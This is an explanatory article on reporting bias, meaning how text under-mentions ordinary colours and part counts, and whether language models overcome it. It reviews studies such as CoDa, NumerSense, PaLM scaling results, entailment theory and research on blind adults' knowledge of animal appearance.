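As in the earlier banana example, text distorts the picture when it names unusual colours more readily than usual ones, not simply when it rarely mentions colour. Detecting this requires comparing the colours in the text with people's ratings. In Google Books, the most frequently named colour matches people's top choice for only 44% of single-colour objects. The text's rank correlation with people (Spearman's, multiplied by 100) is 41.7 for single-colour objects, 47.1 for multi-colour objects and 43.5 for any-colour objects.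 Individual objects vary so much that the two-point gap between the single-colour and any-colour groups could easily be chance. The evidence that text mentions predictable colours less often is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it ranks them less accurately.

### What "5.23% amplification" means

Paik and colleagues then tested fourteen text-only models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa and eight versions of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. The models filled in sentences such as "Most bananas are ___" and "This banana is ___". For RoBERTa and ALBERT, the researchers recorded the probability of each of the eleven colours in the blank. For GPT-2, they put each colour into the sentence and compared the probabilities of the completed sentences.

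The researchers report that the models on average amplify reporting bias by 5.23% for single-colour objects and 6.26% for multi-colour objects, and mitigate it by 0.21% for any-colour objects. For each object, they subtracted the text's rank correlation with people from the model's and multiplied the difference by 100. An amplification of 5.23% therefore means that the models' rank correlation with people was about 0.05 lower than the text's, on a scale from −1 to 1, not that the bias grew by about a twentieth.

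The appendix of the same paper gives the averages separately for Spearman's correlation and for Kendall's, which depends on how many pairs of colours are in the same order in both rankings:

| Model minus text (×100) | Single-colour | Multi-colour | Any-colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | −5.33 | −7.37 | −0.14 |
| Kendall | −5.14 | −5.99 | +0.28 |

Neither row exactly matches the three published percentages, though both are close. The mitigation for any-colour objects becomes a slight amplification with Spearman's measure, so it is best treated as no difference.

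The averages also don't show how much the models differ. By Kendall's measure, twelve of the fourteen did worse than the text on single-colour objects. But four of the ALBERT models fell short by 11 to 16 points each, accounting for three-quarters of the total shortfall. The other ten models averaged only 1.8 points below the text.

### RoBERTa and the choice of measure

The larger of the two RoBERTa models is a clear exception to the general finding. These results are for single-colour objects, where the bias should be strongest. Each row shows how well a source agrees with people's ratings, and lower is better for the last measure.

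| | Spearman (×100) | Top colour correct | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | 41.7 | 43.9% | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia counts | 26.5 | 25.3% | 0.37 |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 47.8 | 42.9% | 0.28 |
| Best ALBERT | 43.7 | 34.3% | 0.30 |
| Best GPT-2 | 40.3 | 40.4% | 0.39 |
| Average of all 14 models | 35.9 | 30.7% | 0.35 |

RoBERTa's colour rankings are closer to people's than the rankings from book counts are, so it mitigates reporting bias by the researchers' definition. On the other two measures, it matches the book counts or does very slightly worse. Its top colour is right for 85 of the 198 objects, compared with 87 for the book counts. For multi-colour and any-colour objects, RoBERTa does better than the book counts on all three measures.

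For single-colour objects, the top colour seems a better measure than Spearman's correlation. The correlation gives equal weight to every place in the ranking, so a model's score for carrots depends mostly on how it orders colours that carrots hardly ever have, such as pink and grey. That order has little to do with reporting bias. Judged by the top colour, RoBERTa reproduces the text's errors without adding to them, while the average model is 13 percentage points worse than the text.

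Jensen–Shannon divergence has a different weakness. People rate shirts as coming in nearly every colour about equally often, so a model that spreads its probability evenly will score well on shirts even if it has learned nothing about them. This may be why, for any-colour objects, the average model has a lower divergence than the book counts do (0.11 against 0.15), although its rankings are no better.

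The result also depends on which text the models are compared with. Compared with the Wikipedia counts, even the average model overcomes some of the bias on all three measures. But Wikipedia is a small sample. Half of the objects appear there about 10,000 times or fewer, and a single-colour object with 10,000 mentions would have a colour in front of it only about 150 times. Some of Wikipedia's poor agreement with people must come from such small numbers. None of the fourteen models learned from Google's scanned books, so neither comparison shows how a model differs from its own training text. Both counts include only colours placed directly before the noun, so they also miss sentences such as "the banana was yellow".

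None of these measures shows whether a model's errors lean towards the colours that writers over-report, but Paik and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that they do. The average of the two rank correlations between models and book counts was about 63 in all three groups, compared with 40 to 43 between models and people. The models clearly learned much of their colour ranking from patterns like those in the books. But a model could resemble the text this closely and still have removed part of the bias, so this result doesn't establish amplification.

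### The best sentence for each object

Paik and colleagues tried several sentences for every object and kept the one whose result agreed best with people's answers, to give the models "ample opportunity to succeed". They scored the models against those same answers, and the text counts got no similar help. Most models still did worse than the text, which strengthens the evidence that they amplify reporting bias. RoBERTa's lead is less convincing because the selection may have produced some of it.

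A later test suggests that RoBERTa's lead is fragile. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used different sentences and a different scoring method, and the larger RoBERTa had a Spearman correlation of only 24 across all of CoDa. Combining the three groups in the earlier results gives about 50 for the same model and 44 for the book counts. Because both the sentences and the scoring changed, it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from no longer using the best-sentence rule.

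The same researchers tested two newer instruction-tuned models, Mistral and Qwen2, each with 7 billion parameters. When scored by the probability of whole sentences, Mistral reached 51 and Qwen2 reached 50. When the prompt gave a few worked examples and asked the models to sort the colours by how common they are, Qwen2 rose to 57 and Mistral fell to 47. All four scores are above the 44 for book counts, and none depended on picking the best sentence for each object.

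Cui and colleagues also found that word probabilities can miss some of what a model has learned. Their method compares a model's internal representations of two sentences, such as "There is a penguin" and "There is a black penguin", and treats a colour as plausible if adding it changes the representation very little. A version of RoBERTa with further training on telling sentences apart by meaning scored 45 with this method and 23 with word probabilities. The original RoBERTa scored about 24 with either, so the improvement depended on the extra training, which may itself have taught the model something about colours.

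They also give one example in which the direction of the error is clear. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both ranked black too high among the colours of sheep. "Black sheep" is an idiom, and writers seldom mention that a sheep is white.

The human ratings also have weaknesses. Workers chose an average of 6.2 colours per object, which makes nearly every object look more varied in colour than it is. Lemons were rated 73% yellow, so a model that put 98% on yellow would be further from the ratings than one that put 80% on it, though probably closer to real lemons. The ratings also reflect only one country. Paik and colleagues point out that carrots come in more colours in parts of Asia than in the United States, and that the colour of American fire hydrants varies from place to place.

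### Legs, wheels and missing parts

People seldom state how many parts a familiar thing has, so researchers have run similar tests on numbers. *Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced NumerSense, a set of sentences with a missing number word, such as "A bird usually has ___ legs". The larger BERT model answered "four". It got 38% of the 1,131 basic sentences right, compared with 46% for the larger RoBERTa model and 30% for GPT-2. People got 90% right without looking anything up. Adding an adjective that didn't affect the correct answer, as in "round wheels", often changed a model's answer.

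The researchers then replaced the animal's name with each of a thousand random words. BERT still preferred "four" for the number of legs, with an average probability of 39%, against 18% for "two". So its answer for birds probably came mostly from the word "legs" rather than "bird". A model could fail to combine two pieces of information in this way even if writers reported everything faithfully.

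The highest score on the public ranking kept by INK Lab, which created NumerSense, is 72.5%. People score 88% on the same mixture of basic and altered sentences. The 72.5% result dates from September 2021 and comes from *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (2021), which gave an 11-billion-parameter model relevant statements written by another model. The ranking lists nothing newer.

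People mention the parts a thing lacks even less often than its ordinary colour. Hardly anyone writes that a sparrow has no wheels. Panas, Seth and Belle (2024), in *Can Large Language Models put 2 and 2 together?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how many of a given part a thing has, using 280 combinations of things and parts. For many, the correct answer was zero. GPT-4 did better overall, but both models had trouble with the zeros, which the researchers attribute to the scarcity of text about what things lack. In early trials, GPT-4 answered that humans have tusks, dorsal fins and at least ten suction cups. GPT-3.5 tended to give a unicycle one of each missing part, a bicycle two and a tricycle three. Reporting bias can explain why the models had so few examples of zero to learn from, but the numbers GPT-3.5 gave for these vehicles came from their names.

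Current models know the usual numbers much better, but they often give them even when a picture shows otherwise. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen multimodal models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The models counted correctly in 91.6% of ordinary pictures but only 49.5% of altered ones, such as a rabbit with four ears. People got 97.5% of the altered pictures right. In 77% of their mistakes on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. They were most likely to do so when the researchers had removed a part, such as one of an animal's four legs.

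An earlier group of models failed even more often. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models that made no mistakes on unaltered pictures. When an animal had one extra leg, the models counted its legs correctly only 2% of the time. Such errors are strong evidence that the models have learned the ordinary number, since the picture shows a different one. But these models learned from images as well as text, so we can't tell from these results whether text alone would have taught them that birds have two legs.

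## Do larger models get ordinary colours right?

Paik and colleagues tested colour on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. In 2022, Liu and colleagues ran the same test, CoDa, on text-only models with up to 540 billion. The largest models gave an object's usual colour far more often than counts from books did, and the researchers concluded that very large models can overcome this kind of reporting bias. Their results support this well when the prompt includes at least one worked example, but without one, the largest model ranks colours about as badly as the counts do.

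### One sentence for every object

The models came from three families, Google's T5 and PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3. All of them had to complete the same sentence for each of CoDa's 521 objects:

"It is known that most bananas have the color ___"

Each of the eleven colours gets a score, which is its log probability as the next word:

$$S(c) = \log P(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

The model's answer is the colour with the highest score, and it is correct if people rated that colour as the object's most common. The one-shot prompt starts with an example that gives the correct colour of another object, picked at random from CoDa, such as "most carrots have the color orange". The five-shot prompt starts with five such examples.

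The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The sizes of the GPT-3 models are outside estimates, because OpenAI did not publish them.

| Model | Parameters | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 770 million | 21.1 | 19.4 | 17.9 |
| T5 | 3 billion | 44.3 | 39.0 | 42.4 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 50.9 | 47.2 | 48.0 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 17.9 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 27.6 | 27.6 | 28.8 |
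| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 33.6 | 40.1 | 42.4 |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 175 billion | 55.5 | 61.8 | 63.1 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 29.6 | 39.9 | 43.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 34.2 | 50.1 | 58.2 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 42.6 | 63.9 | 64.9 |

For 36.3% of the objects, the colour mentioned most often in Google Books is correct. Within every model family, larger models did as well as or better than smaller ones, however many examples the prompt contained. But without examples, the 3-billion-parameter T5 beat the largest PaLM, and the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did slightly worse than the Google Books counts.

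The gains were greatest for single-colour objects such as carrots, where reporting bias should be strongest. With five examples, GPT-3 davinci got 82.3% of these right and the largest PaLM 80.8%, compared with 43.9% for the book counts. These figures may be too low, because when Liu and colleagues looked at ten of PaLM's mistakes on single-colour objects, they found only one clear error, calling picnic baskets red. In other cases PaLM answered yellow for mangoes where people had chosen orange, or black for scorpions where people had chosen brown. Two of the ten may still come from skewed text. PaLM answered grey for kangaroos and white for potatoes, perhaps because writers use "grey kangaroo" and "white potato" to tell one kind from another.

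If anything, the comparison favours the older models. Paik and colleagues kept the best of several sentences for each object, which gave the larger RoBERTa model a score of 37.6%. With the single sentence above, RoBERTa scored 7.3%, below the 9% expected from random guessing among eleven colours. A badly suited sentence can evidently hide much of what a model has learned, so PaLM's low scores without examples don't prove that it lacked the knowledge.

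### Closer to people or closer to books?

A model could name more of the usual colours and still take most of its ranking from word patterns. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each model's full ranking of the eleven colours with people's ratings and with the book counts. These are the Spearman correlations, multiplied by 100:

| Model | People, no examples | Books, no examples | People, five examples | Books, five examples |
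|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 41.0 | 63.5 | 47.1 | 57.1 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 52.8 | 65.0 | 62.3 | 55.9 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 34.7 | 61.5 | 52.6 | 62.0 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 33.5 | 64.4 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 46.0 | 66.3 | 66.2 | 60.1 |

(For GPT-3 without examples, the paper's main results mix two measures. They give Kendall's correlation with people, 43.1 for the largest model, beside Spearman's correlation with books. The figures here are the Spearman values from the appendix.)

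When the largest PaLM is given five examples, its ranking correlates more closely with people's (66.2) than with the books' (60.1). This is the key evidence that it overcame the bias, because the books' ranking has a correlation of only 44.2 with people's, and a model that merely copied the books could not have reached 66.2.

Without examples, the same model's correlation is 66.3 with the books and 46.0 with people (44.0 in the appendix). It correlates with people about as well as the books do, so on this measure it reproduces the skew. The two smaller PaLM models correlate with people less well than the books do. Liu and colleagues don't mention this in their abstract, but in a footnote they call PaLM's results without examples "relatively poor" and leave the cause to future work. PaLM's top answers were somewhat better than its rankings, since even without examples it got 53.0% of single-colour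 objects right, nine points more than the book counts.

GPT-3 davinci overcame part of the bias without examples, with a correlation of 52.8. But this result may not reflect only what a model learns by predicting text, because the version name given in the paper, davinci-002, and the end of its training data in June 2021 match a model that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. The smaller GPT-3 models had data only up to October 2019. The three PaLM models are a cleaner comparison, and they depend most on examples.

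Liu and colleagues also argue that the largest models start to move away from the text statistics, but the evidence is thin. With five examples, PaLM's correlation with the books fell from 62.0 to 60.1 between the smallest model and the largest, and GPT-3's fell by about one point in the last step up in size. A model that ranked colours exactly as people do would have a correlation of only 44 with the books. At 60, PaLM's ranking still matches much of the books' ranking where the books differ from people, though some of these differences may involve colours that an object hardly ever has.

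### What can one example teach?

One example in the prompt raised the largest PaLM's score from 42.6% to 63.9%, and four more added only one point. Being told that most carrots are orange can't teach a model the colours of 520 other things, so PaLM must have learned most of those colours in training but failed to give many of them when the prompt had no examples.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways examples can help a model. It may recognise the task and apply what it already knows, or it may learn a connection from the examples that it had not met in training. They found that extra examples keep improving learning but not recognition. PaLM's sudden jump and quick levelling-off look like recognition. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports the same pattern on a task that draws on existing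 knowledge, where one example raised accuracy from 0 to 70% and further examples added little. On a task the model had to work out from the examples, it needed more than seven to pass 80%.

The benefit of one example also grew with size, from 10 points for the smallest PaLM to 16 and then 21. That makes sense if the example only clarifies the task, because clarifying it helps more when the model has learned more colours.

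It is less clear what PaLM still had to recognise, since the sentence already contains "most" and "color" and only colours count as answers. By Grice's maxim, someone who writes about the colour of bananas usually has something less obvious to say than that they are yellow. A sentence about orange carrots may make it more likely that the text is a quiz or a children's book, where writers do state the obvious. If so, the example changes the kind of writing the model predicts without changing its knowledge of the world. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but one could check whether true but surprising examples, such as an object whose colour few people know, help less than orange carrots do.

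Their experiments show how much the results depend on wording. Without examples, GPT-3 davinci named the usual colour for 55.5% of objects when the sentence had "most", 49.9% with "all", 27.3% with "some", 22.5% with "few" and 14.0% with "no". These drops are largely appropriate, since it is false that few bananas are yellow. But with "some", the model matched the usual colour less often than the book counts did, so changing one word can make the same model look better or worse than the text. Another version, "It is common sense that the color of most bananas are", scored 62.2%, almost as much as the original sentence with five examples.

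Examples help with other questions and models too. For *ImageNetVC*, Xia, Dong and colleagues (2023) had people write questions about what they saw in sets of photographs, such as the colour of a Samoyed's body. On the 557 questions about colour, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 67.9% when the prompt included examples, while people scored 91.2%. For LLaMA, a text-only model, examples also reduced the differences in results between prompts. On questions about whether things have a certain part, they raised the correlation between the 7-billion-parameter version's confidence and its accuracy from 0.57 to 0.98. So probabilities measured without examples may misrepresent both what a model has learned and how likely its answers are to be right.

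### What the book counts miss

The book counts include a colour only when it comes directly before the object's name. Liu and colleagues point out that a large model may have memorised longer passages that state the usual colour, or learned that writers seldom put unusual colours in sentences with "most". In either case, the text would reflect objects' usual colours more accurately than the counts suggest. The models would still have given better answers than the counts, but more by overcoming the limits of a crude count than by overcoming a skew in everything people write.

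The books are also not what these models learned from. Liu and colleagues doubt that the books differ enough from the training data to explain scores above 80%, but they did not count colours in the real training data. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, came closer by using part of RedPajama, a public imitation of the first Llama models' training data. They found the two colours that occur most often with each object, then tested whether the gap between the two counts predicts when a small Llama 3.2 model will clearly prefer the more frequent colour.

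Even when simple counts come from more suitable text, they predict the model's preferences only weakly, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, Llama 3.2 learned from different data than the first Llama models, and Gong and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned version. They also didn't compare its preferences with people's ratings, so the part that counts don't explain could be either better knowledge or noise.

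Colour may be one of the easier things to get right. Kamath and colleagues argue this about models that learn from captioned images, because colour words are common and a colour looks similar from one object to another. Black shoes are about the same colour as a black horse, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. Visual similarity applies less to a model that has never seen an image, but the frequency of colour words should help it too.

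### Newer models and leaked answers

No one seems to have published CoDa results from 2025 or 2026 for a text-only model as large as PaLM. Results for smaller models suggest that the model sizes in the 2022 table are out of date. In Cui and colleagues' tests, Mistral and Qwen2 agreed with people about as well as a similarly sized PaLM model given five examples, and much better than the same PaLM model given none. The newer models had instruction tuning and different prompts, so better pretraining may not be the only reason they did well.

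Cui and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose the more common of two colours for each object, and both were right about 94% of the time. Guessing would score 50% on that task but 9% with eleven colours, so these scores aren't comparable with PaLM's 65%.

Small text-only models still make many mistakes on harder questions. In *LaMI*, Yariv, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) tested versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the questions that Xia and colleagues had collected, which cover shapes, materials and parts as well as colours. The models got between 52% and 55% right. In a separate example, Llama 3 answered that an emperor penguin's belly is yellow. The belly is white, but a writer would mention the yellow patches near the bird's neck.

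Such answers may understate what the models have learned. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) used simple classifiers to predict objects' attributes from models' internal representations. The text-only models Gemma-2B and DeBERTa v3 ranked high among those tested, although models with visual training did better on one of the two datasets.

Leaked answers probably don't explain the 2022 results. Paik and colleagues released CoDa in October 2021, after the training data for T5 and GPT-3 was collected. The dates of PaLM's data are unknown, but PaLM did little better than GPT-3. The risk of leakage is greater for newer models, because the ratings are in a public code repository and many papers now repeat that bananas are yellow and sheep are white. But Qwen2's best correlation with human ratings, 57, is lower than PaLM's 66, which suggests that Qwen2 had not memorised the ratings. A convincing test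 of the largest current models would need new objects and ratings that nobody has put online.

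## How can a model learn from text what people leave unsaid?

With a few examples in the prompt, the largest PaLM model got most objects' usual colours right, though it had learned only from text. Text must therefore contain information about ordinary colours that simple counts miss. Some of it is indirect, because people who leave a fact out still write as though it were true, but some may be direct, since a children's book may well state that bananas are yellow.

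### Sentences that take the ordinary for granted

Gordon and Van Durme listed four constructions from which a program could learn what is normally true. One is the *presupposition*, a belief that the speaker expects others to share. For example, "both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs, and "I forgot the money to buy groceries" presupposes that people buy things with money.

A sentence that expresses a *disconfirmed expectation* reveals what the speaker thought would happen. In "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", the word "but" shows that dropped glasses often break. Such sentences can also indicate how often something happens. For example, "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day. The inference needs care, because a remark that someone hasn't written a book in years is evidence only about people who write books.

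In an *implicit denial*, the speaker mentions an exception because the opposite is normal. "The tree had no branches" would be strange to say if most trees had none. Some denials are much less informative. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" implies that pencils aren't always blue, but not that they are usually yellow.

People also mention ordinary events to identify a person or thing. In "the man I met yesterday", the meeting serves only to identify the man, so it doesn't have to be newsworthy. But this construction still favours memorable events. Gordon and Van Durme found many more references to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed".

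Simply counting how often a text describes an object as a certain colour can mislead. "The bananas are still green" adds one to the count for green, but a reader can infer from "still" that bananas turn some other colour. A language model predicts each word from everything before it, so it can in principle learn from "still" as well as from "green".

These constructions are better evidence of what is normal than of how common it is. A reader can infer from "a tree without branches" that trees normally have branches, but not whether 90% or 99.9% of them do. People also use these constructions only when something has gone wrong. They drop glasses and lose sleep, and write about it, but they almost never have occasion to write that they hadn't blinked all day.

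Collecting more sentences of the same kind doesn't necessarily help either. When people rated 480 claims that the Knext program had extracted from text, they found claims extracted two or more times more acceptable than those extracted only once, but extractions beyond the second made no difference. Some repeated phrases are misleading, such as "when pigs fly", from which Knext extracted the claim that pigs may fly. Gordon and Van Durme suggest giving more weight to a claim supported by several different constructions than to one supported only by repetitions of a single phrase.

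### From the text back to the world

In the earlier banana example, 90% of bananas were yellow, but yellow made up only 31% of the colours that writers named. They named the colour in 1% of mentions of yellow bananas and 20% of mentions of green ones. A reader who knows these rates can reverse the distortion by dividing each colour's text share by its naming rate and rescaling the results to add up to one:

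$$W(c) = \frac{T(c)/r(c)}{\sum_{c'} T(c')/r(c')}$$

For yellow, 0.31 divided by 0.01 is 31. For green, 0.69 divided by 0.20 is 3.45. Yellow's share of the total is 31 out of 34.45, or 90%, which is the true figure.

Writers in the example are 20 times as likely to name the colour of a green banana as that of a yellow one. Other assumptions about this ratio give different answers from the same text:

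| Assumed ratio of green's naming rate to yellow's | Estimated share yellow | Estimated share green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | 69% | 31% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 20 (correct) | 90% | 10% |
| 40 | 95% | 5% |
| 100 | 98% | 2% |

Any ratio above about 2.2 puts yellow first, so even a very rough idea of what writers leave out is enough to find the usual colour. Estimating how common the exceptions are is much harder. Halving the correct ratio raises the estimate for green from 10% to 18%, and doubling it lowers the estimate to 5%.

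The mentions without a colour can help a model work out the ratio, which the named colours alone don't reveal. Of 1,000 mentions in the example, 9 include "yellow", 20 include "green" and 971 include neither. Suppose a model had learned from other fruit that writers state an obvious colour about 1% of the time. If yellow is the obvious colour, its 9 mentions represent about 900 yellow bananas, and the model doesn't need the rate for green. If green were the obvious colour, its 20 mentions would represent about 2,000 green bananas, which is impossible with only 1,000 mentions in total.

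This method's weakness is that naming rates vary. With an assumed rate of 2% instead of 1%, the model would estimate that only 45% of bananas are yellow. Real rates vary more than that. Paik and colleagues' rate for single-colour objects was almost four times as high in Google Books as in Wikipedia. To learn the right rate for a particular kind of writing, a model would need some objects whose colours it had already learned in another way.

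Researchers have built programs that treat an omission as evidence. Gordon and Van Durme describe work at Oregon State University based on the observation that people who call someone a Canadian citizen seldom add that the person was born in Canada. If the person had been born in Egypt, the writer would probably say "an Egyptian-born Canadian". So when the text gives no birthplace, it is more likely that the person was born in Canada.

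Language models may or may not learn colours by anything like the banana calculation, and their correct answers don't settle the matter.

### What silence reveals about meaning

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that under idealised conditions, what speakers avoid saying reveals which sentences entail which others. One sentence *entails* another if the second is true whenever the first is, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Someone who has just said that they have two cats has no reason to add that they have a cat, but might well add that one is orange.

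The proof assumes speakers who weigh the information in a text against its cost, such as its length. If $w$ is the state of the world as the speaker believes it to be, the probability of producing the text $z$ is

$$p(z \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha I(z;w) - c(z)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the information the text gives a listener, $c$ is the text's cost, and $\alpha$ is the weight the speaker puts on information. A language model never observes $w$. It learns only from texts by many speakers with different beliefs, so the probabilities it learns are averages over those speakers.

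The theorem is that sentence $x$ entails sentence $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

where the dollar sign marks the end of a text. The right-hand side compares how often speakers repeat $y$ with how often they stop after saying it once. Since a repetition adds no information, this ratio shows how rarely speakers say $y$ when it is pointless. The left-hand side makes the same comparison for saying $y$ after $x$. If the two ratios are equal, $y$ is just as pointless after $x$ as after itself, so $x$ must already imply it.

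For example, suppose that after saying "I have a cat", speakers repeat the sentence a thousand times less often than they stop. They should then also say "I have a cat" after "I have two cats" a thousand times less often than they stop there. They should say it more often after "I have a dog", because there it gives new information.

The proof requires accurate probabilities for texts that hardly anyone writes. Merrill and colleagues estimate that calculating these from counts would take about ten billion sentences for pairs of four-word sentences, which is roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about ten million times as many for pairs of ten-word sentences. A language model might need less data, since it can generalise from similar sentences. In a test on an artificial language with only seven utterances, even a very simple model distinguished entailed pairs from others better than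 counts did. The researchers doubted that existing models could do this with real language.

The theorem also covers only what must be true, not what is usually true. Applied to a perfect model of such speakers, the formula would show that if there are two cats, there is at least one, but it would not give the share of bananas that are yellow.

### When people repeat themselves

Two years later, two of the same researchers and their colleagues tested the theorem on real models and found the opposite of the predicted pattern. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2 and several collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. Each pair's score was the logarithm of the left-hand ratio divided by the right-hand one. By the theorem, entailed pairs should score close to zero and the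 rest should score higher, but the entailed pairs tended to have the higher scores.

The reversed test identified entailment better than chance on all these collections, though far from perfectly. Models that predicted text better also did better on the test. The original direction still worked for pairs that depend on "and" or "or", and it mostly worked for pairs that depend on numbers.

The likely reason is that people are more redundant than the theory assumes. The researchers took runs of six sentences from several kinds of writing, used two programs to find cases in which the first five implied the sixth, then checked the results by hand. In one case, a reviewer annoyed to find a lemon in a glass of beer added, "Not an orange- a lemon." The share of implied sentences ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. The researchers roughly estimate that people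 who always avoided redundancy would write fewer than one such sentence in 20,000. About 44% of the implied sentences repeated an earlier statement, and 36% gave a summary or a conclusion.

These figures show how much depends on the assumptions about what people leave out. A wrong assumption about redundancy reversed the test, much as a wrong naming ratio can put green bananas ahead of yellow ones. The models learned the pattern from the way people actually write, without needing a correct theory. However, Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the models' probabilities could also have caused the reversal. The figures also don't show that people often state common knowledge, such as that lemons are yellow, because the reviewer was repeating a complaint.

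### Trying broken expectations on COPA

Shwartz and Choi tested whether disconfirmed expectations, one of Gordon and Van Durme's constructions, could improve models' answers on COPA, the multiple-choice test of causes and effects. Earlier researchers had tried to collect disconfirmed expectations from text but found too few. A language model can assign a probability to any sentence, so the exact sentence doesn't have to be found in text.

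In one example, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the model must choose whether she loses her appetite or pours milk in the bowl as a result. Shwartz and Choi added sentences in which the expected effect fails to happen, such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite." If losing one's appetite is the normal result, that sentence should sound more natural than "Yet, somehow she did not pour milk in the bowl." The model's answer was the option in the sentence, original or added, to which it gave the highest probability.

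The additions lowered accuracy for four of the five models. GPT fell from 0.59 to 0.56, the smaller XLNet from 0.55 to 0.49, and the larger XLNet and the largest GPT-2 by 0.01 each. Only the smallest GPT-2 improved, by 0.01. Shwartz and Choi attribute the failures to negation. In one highly ranked sentence, someone "ran out of onions", yet the cook's eyes strangely "did not water". This makes no sense, because running out of onions wouldn't make anyone's eyes water. The model had learned to associate onions with watering eyes but gave too little weight to "ran out" and "not".

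Two limits weaken this result as evidence against learning from such constructions. The experiment measured whether the models could use a disconfirmed expectation when answering a question, not whether they had learned anything from the ones in their training text, and all the models date from 2018 and 2019. The onion example still shows a real obstacle. A model that learns mainly which words occur together will learn the same thing from "the glass broke" and "the glass didn't break", and will miss the expectation that "but" signals.

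### What blind people learn from sighted people's language

People who are blind from birth also have to learn about colour through language. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) had 20 blind and 20 sighted adults sort the names of 30 animals into groups by shape, skin texture and colour. The correlation between the two groups' sortings was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants grouped polar bears, sheep and swans as white animals, while the blind participants' sortings showed no such colour groups.

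Colour was also the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted participants usually needed only a word or two for a colour group and largely agreed on the words, while their descriptions of shapes were long and varied. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. This kind of inference works fairly well for shape and texture but not for colour, since you can't infer that a polar bear is white from the fact that it is a bear.

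Programs can use the same shortcut. Gordon and Van Durme describe a later extension of Knext that assumes nearly all members of a kind have the same body parts, even parts that text hardly mentions. This rule corrects for how rarely text mentions spleens, but no similar rule gives the colour of a polar bear.

In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) offered a simpler explanation for the results on colour, which is that sighted people can easily describe animals' colours but seldom do. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the same 30 animals. For 23 of them, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one, and typical colours made up only 25% of all colours mentioned.

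We can apply the banana calculation to these counts. If 95% of the animals that people talk about have the typical colour, speakers would have to be 57 times as likely to name an untypical colour as a typical one to produce that 25%. But Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance*, point out that many of these mentions, such as "Pink Panther" and "Red Lion Hotel", don't describe animals at all. Dividing by a naming rate can't correct for such mentions. A listener has to recognise that these phrases are names, and that "this crow is white" is about one bird while "crows are black" is about the whole kind.

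Blind people seem to make these distinctions. In the same reply, Kim and colleagues report that blind participants named typical colours more often than untypical ones, even though they would have heard the untypical ones mentioned more often. Simple word statistics do worse. *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) discusses a program that learned from which words appear in similar contexts. It matched people's judgments of animals' shapes but not of their textures, and it made mistakes that people never make, such as assigning feathers to goldfish.

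In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. Many colours serve a purpose in half of the objects, such as a fairy tale book, but not in the rest, such as an instruction manual. Individual sighted people's answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.59 for blind people. GPT-4's answers had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted individuals.

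Blind people's estimates correlated at 0.82 with how useful colour is to an object's purpose. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 also gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether the model reasoned about purposes or drew on its memory of similar text.

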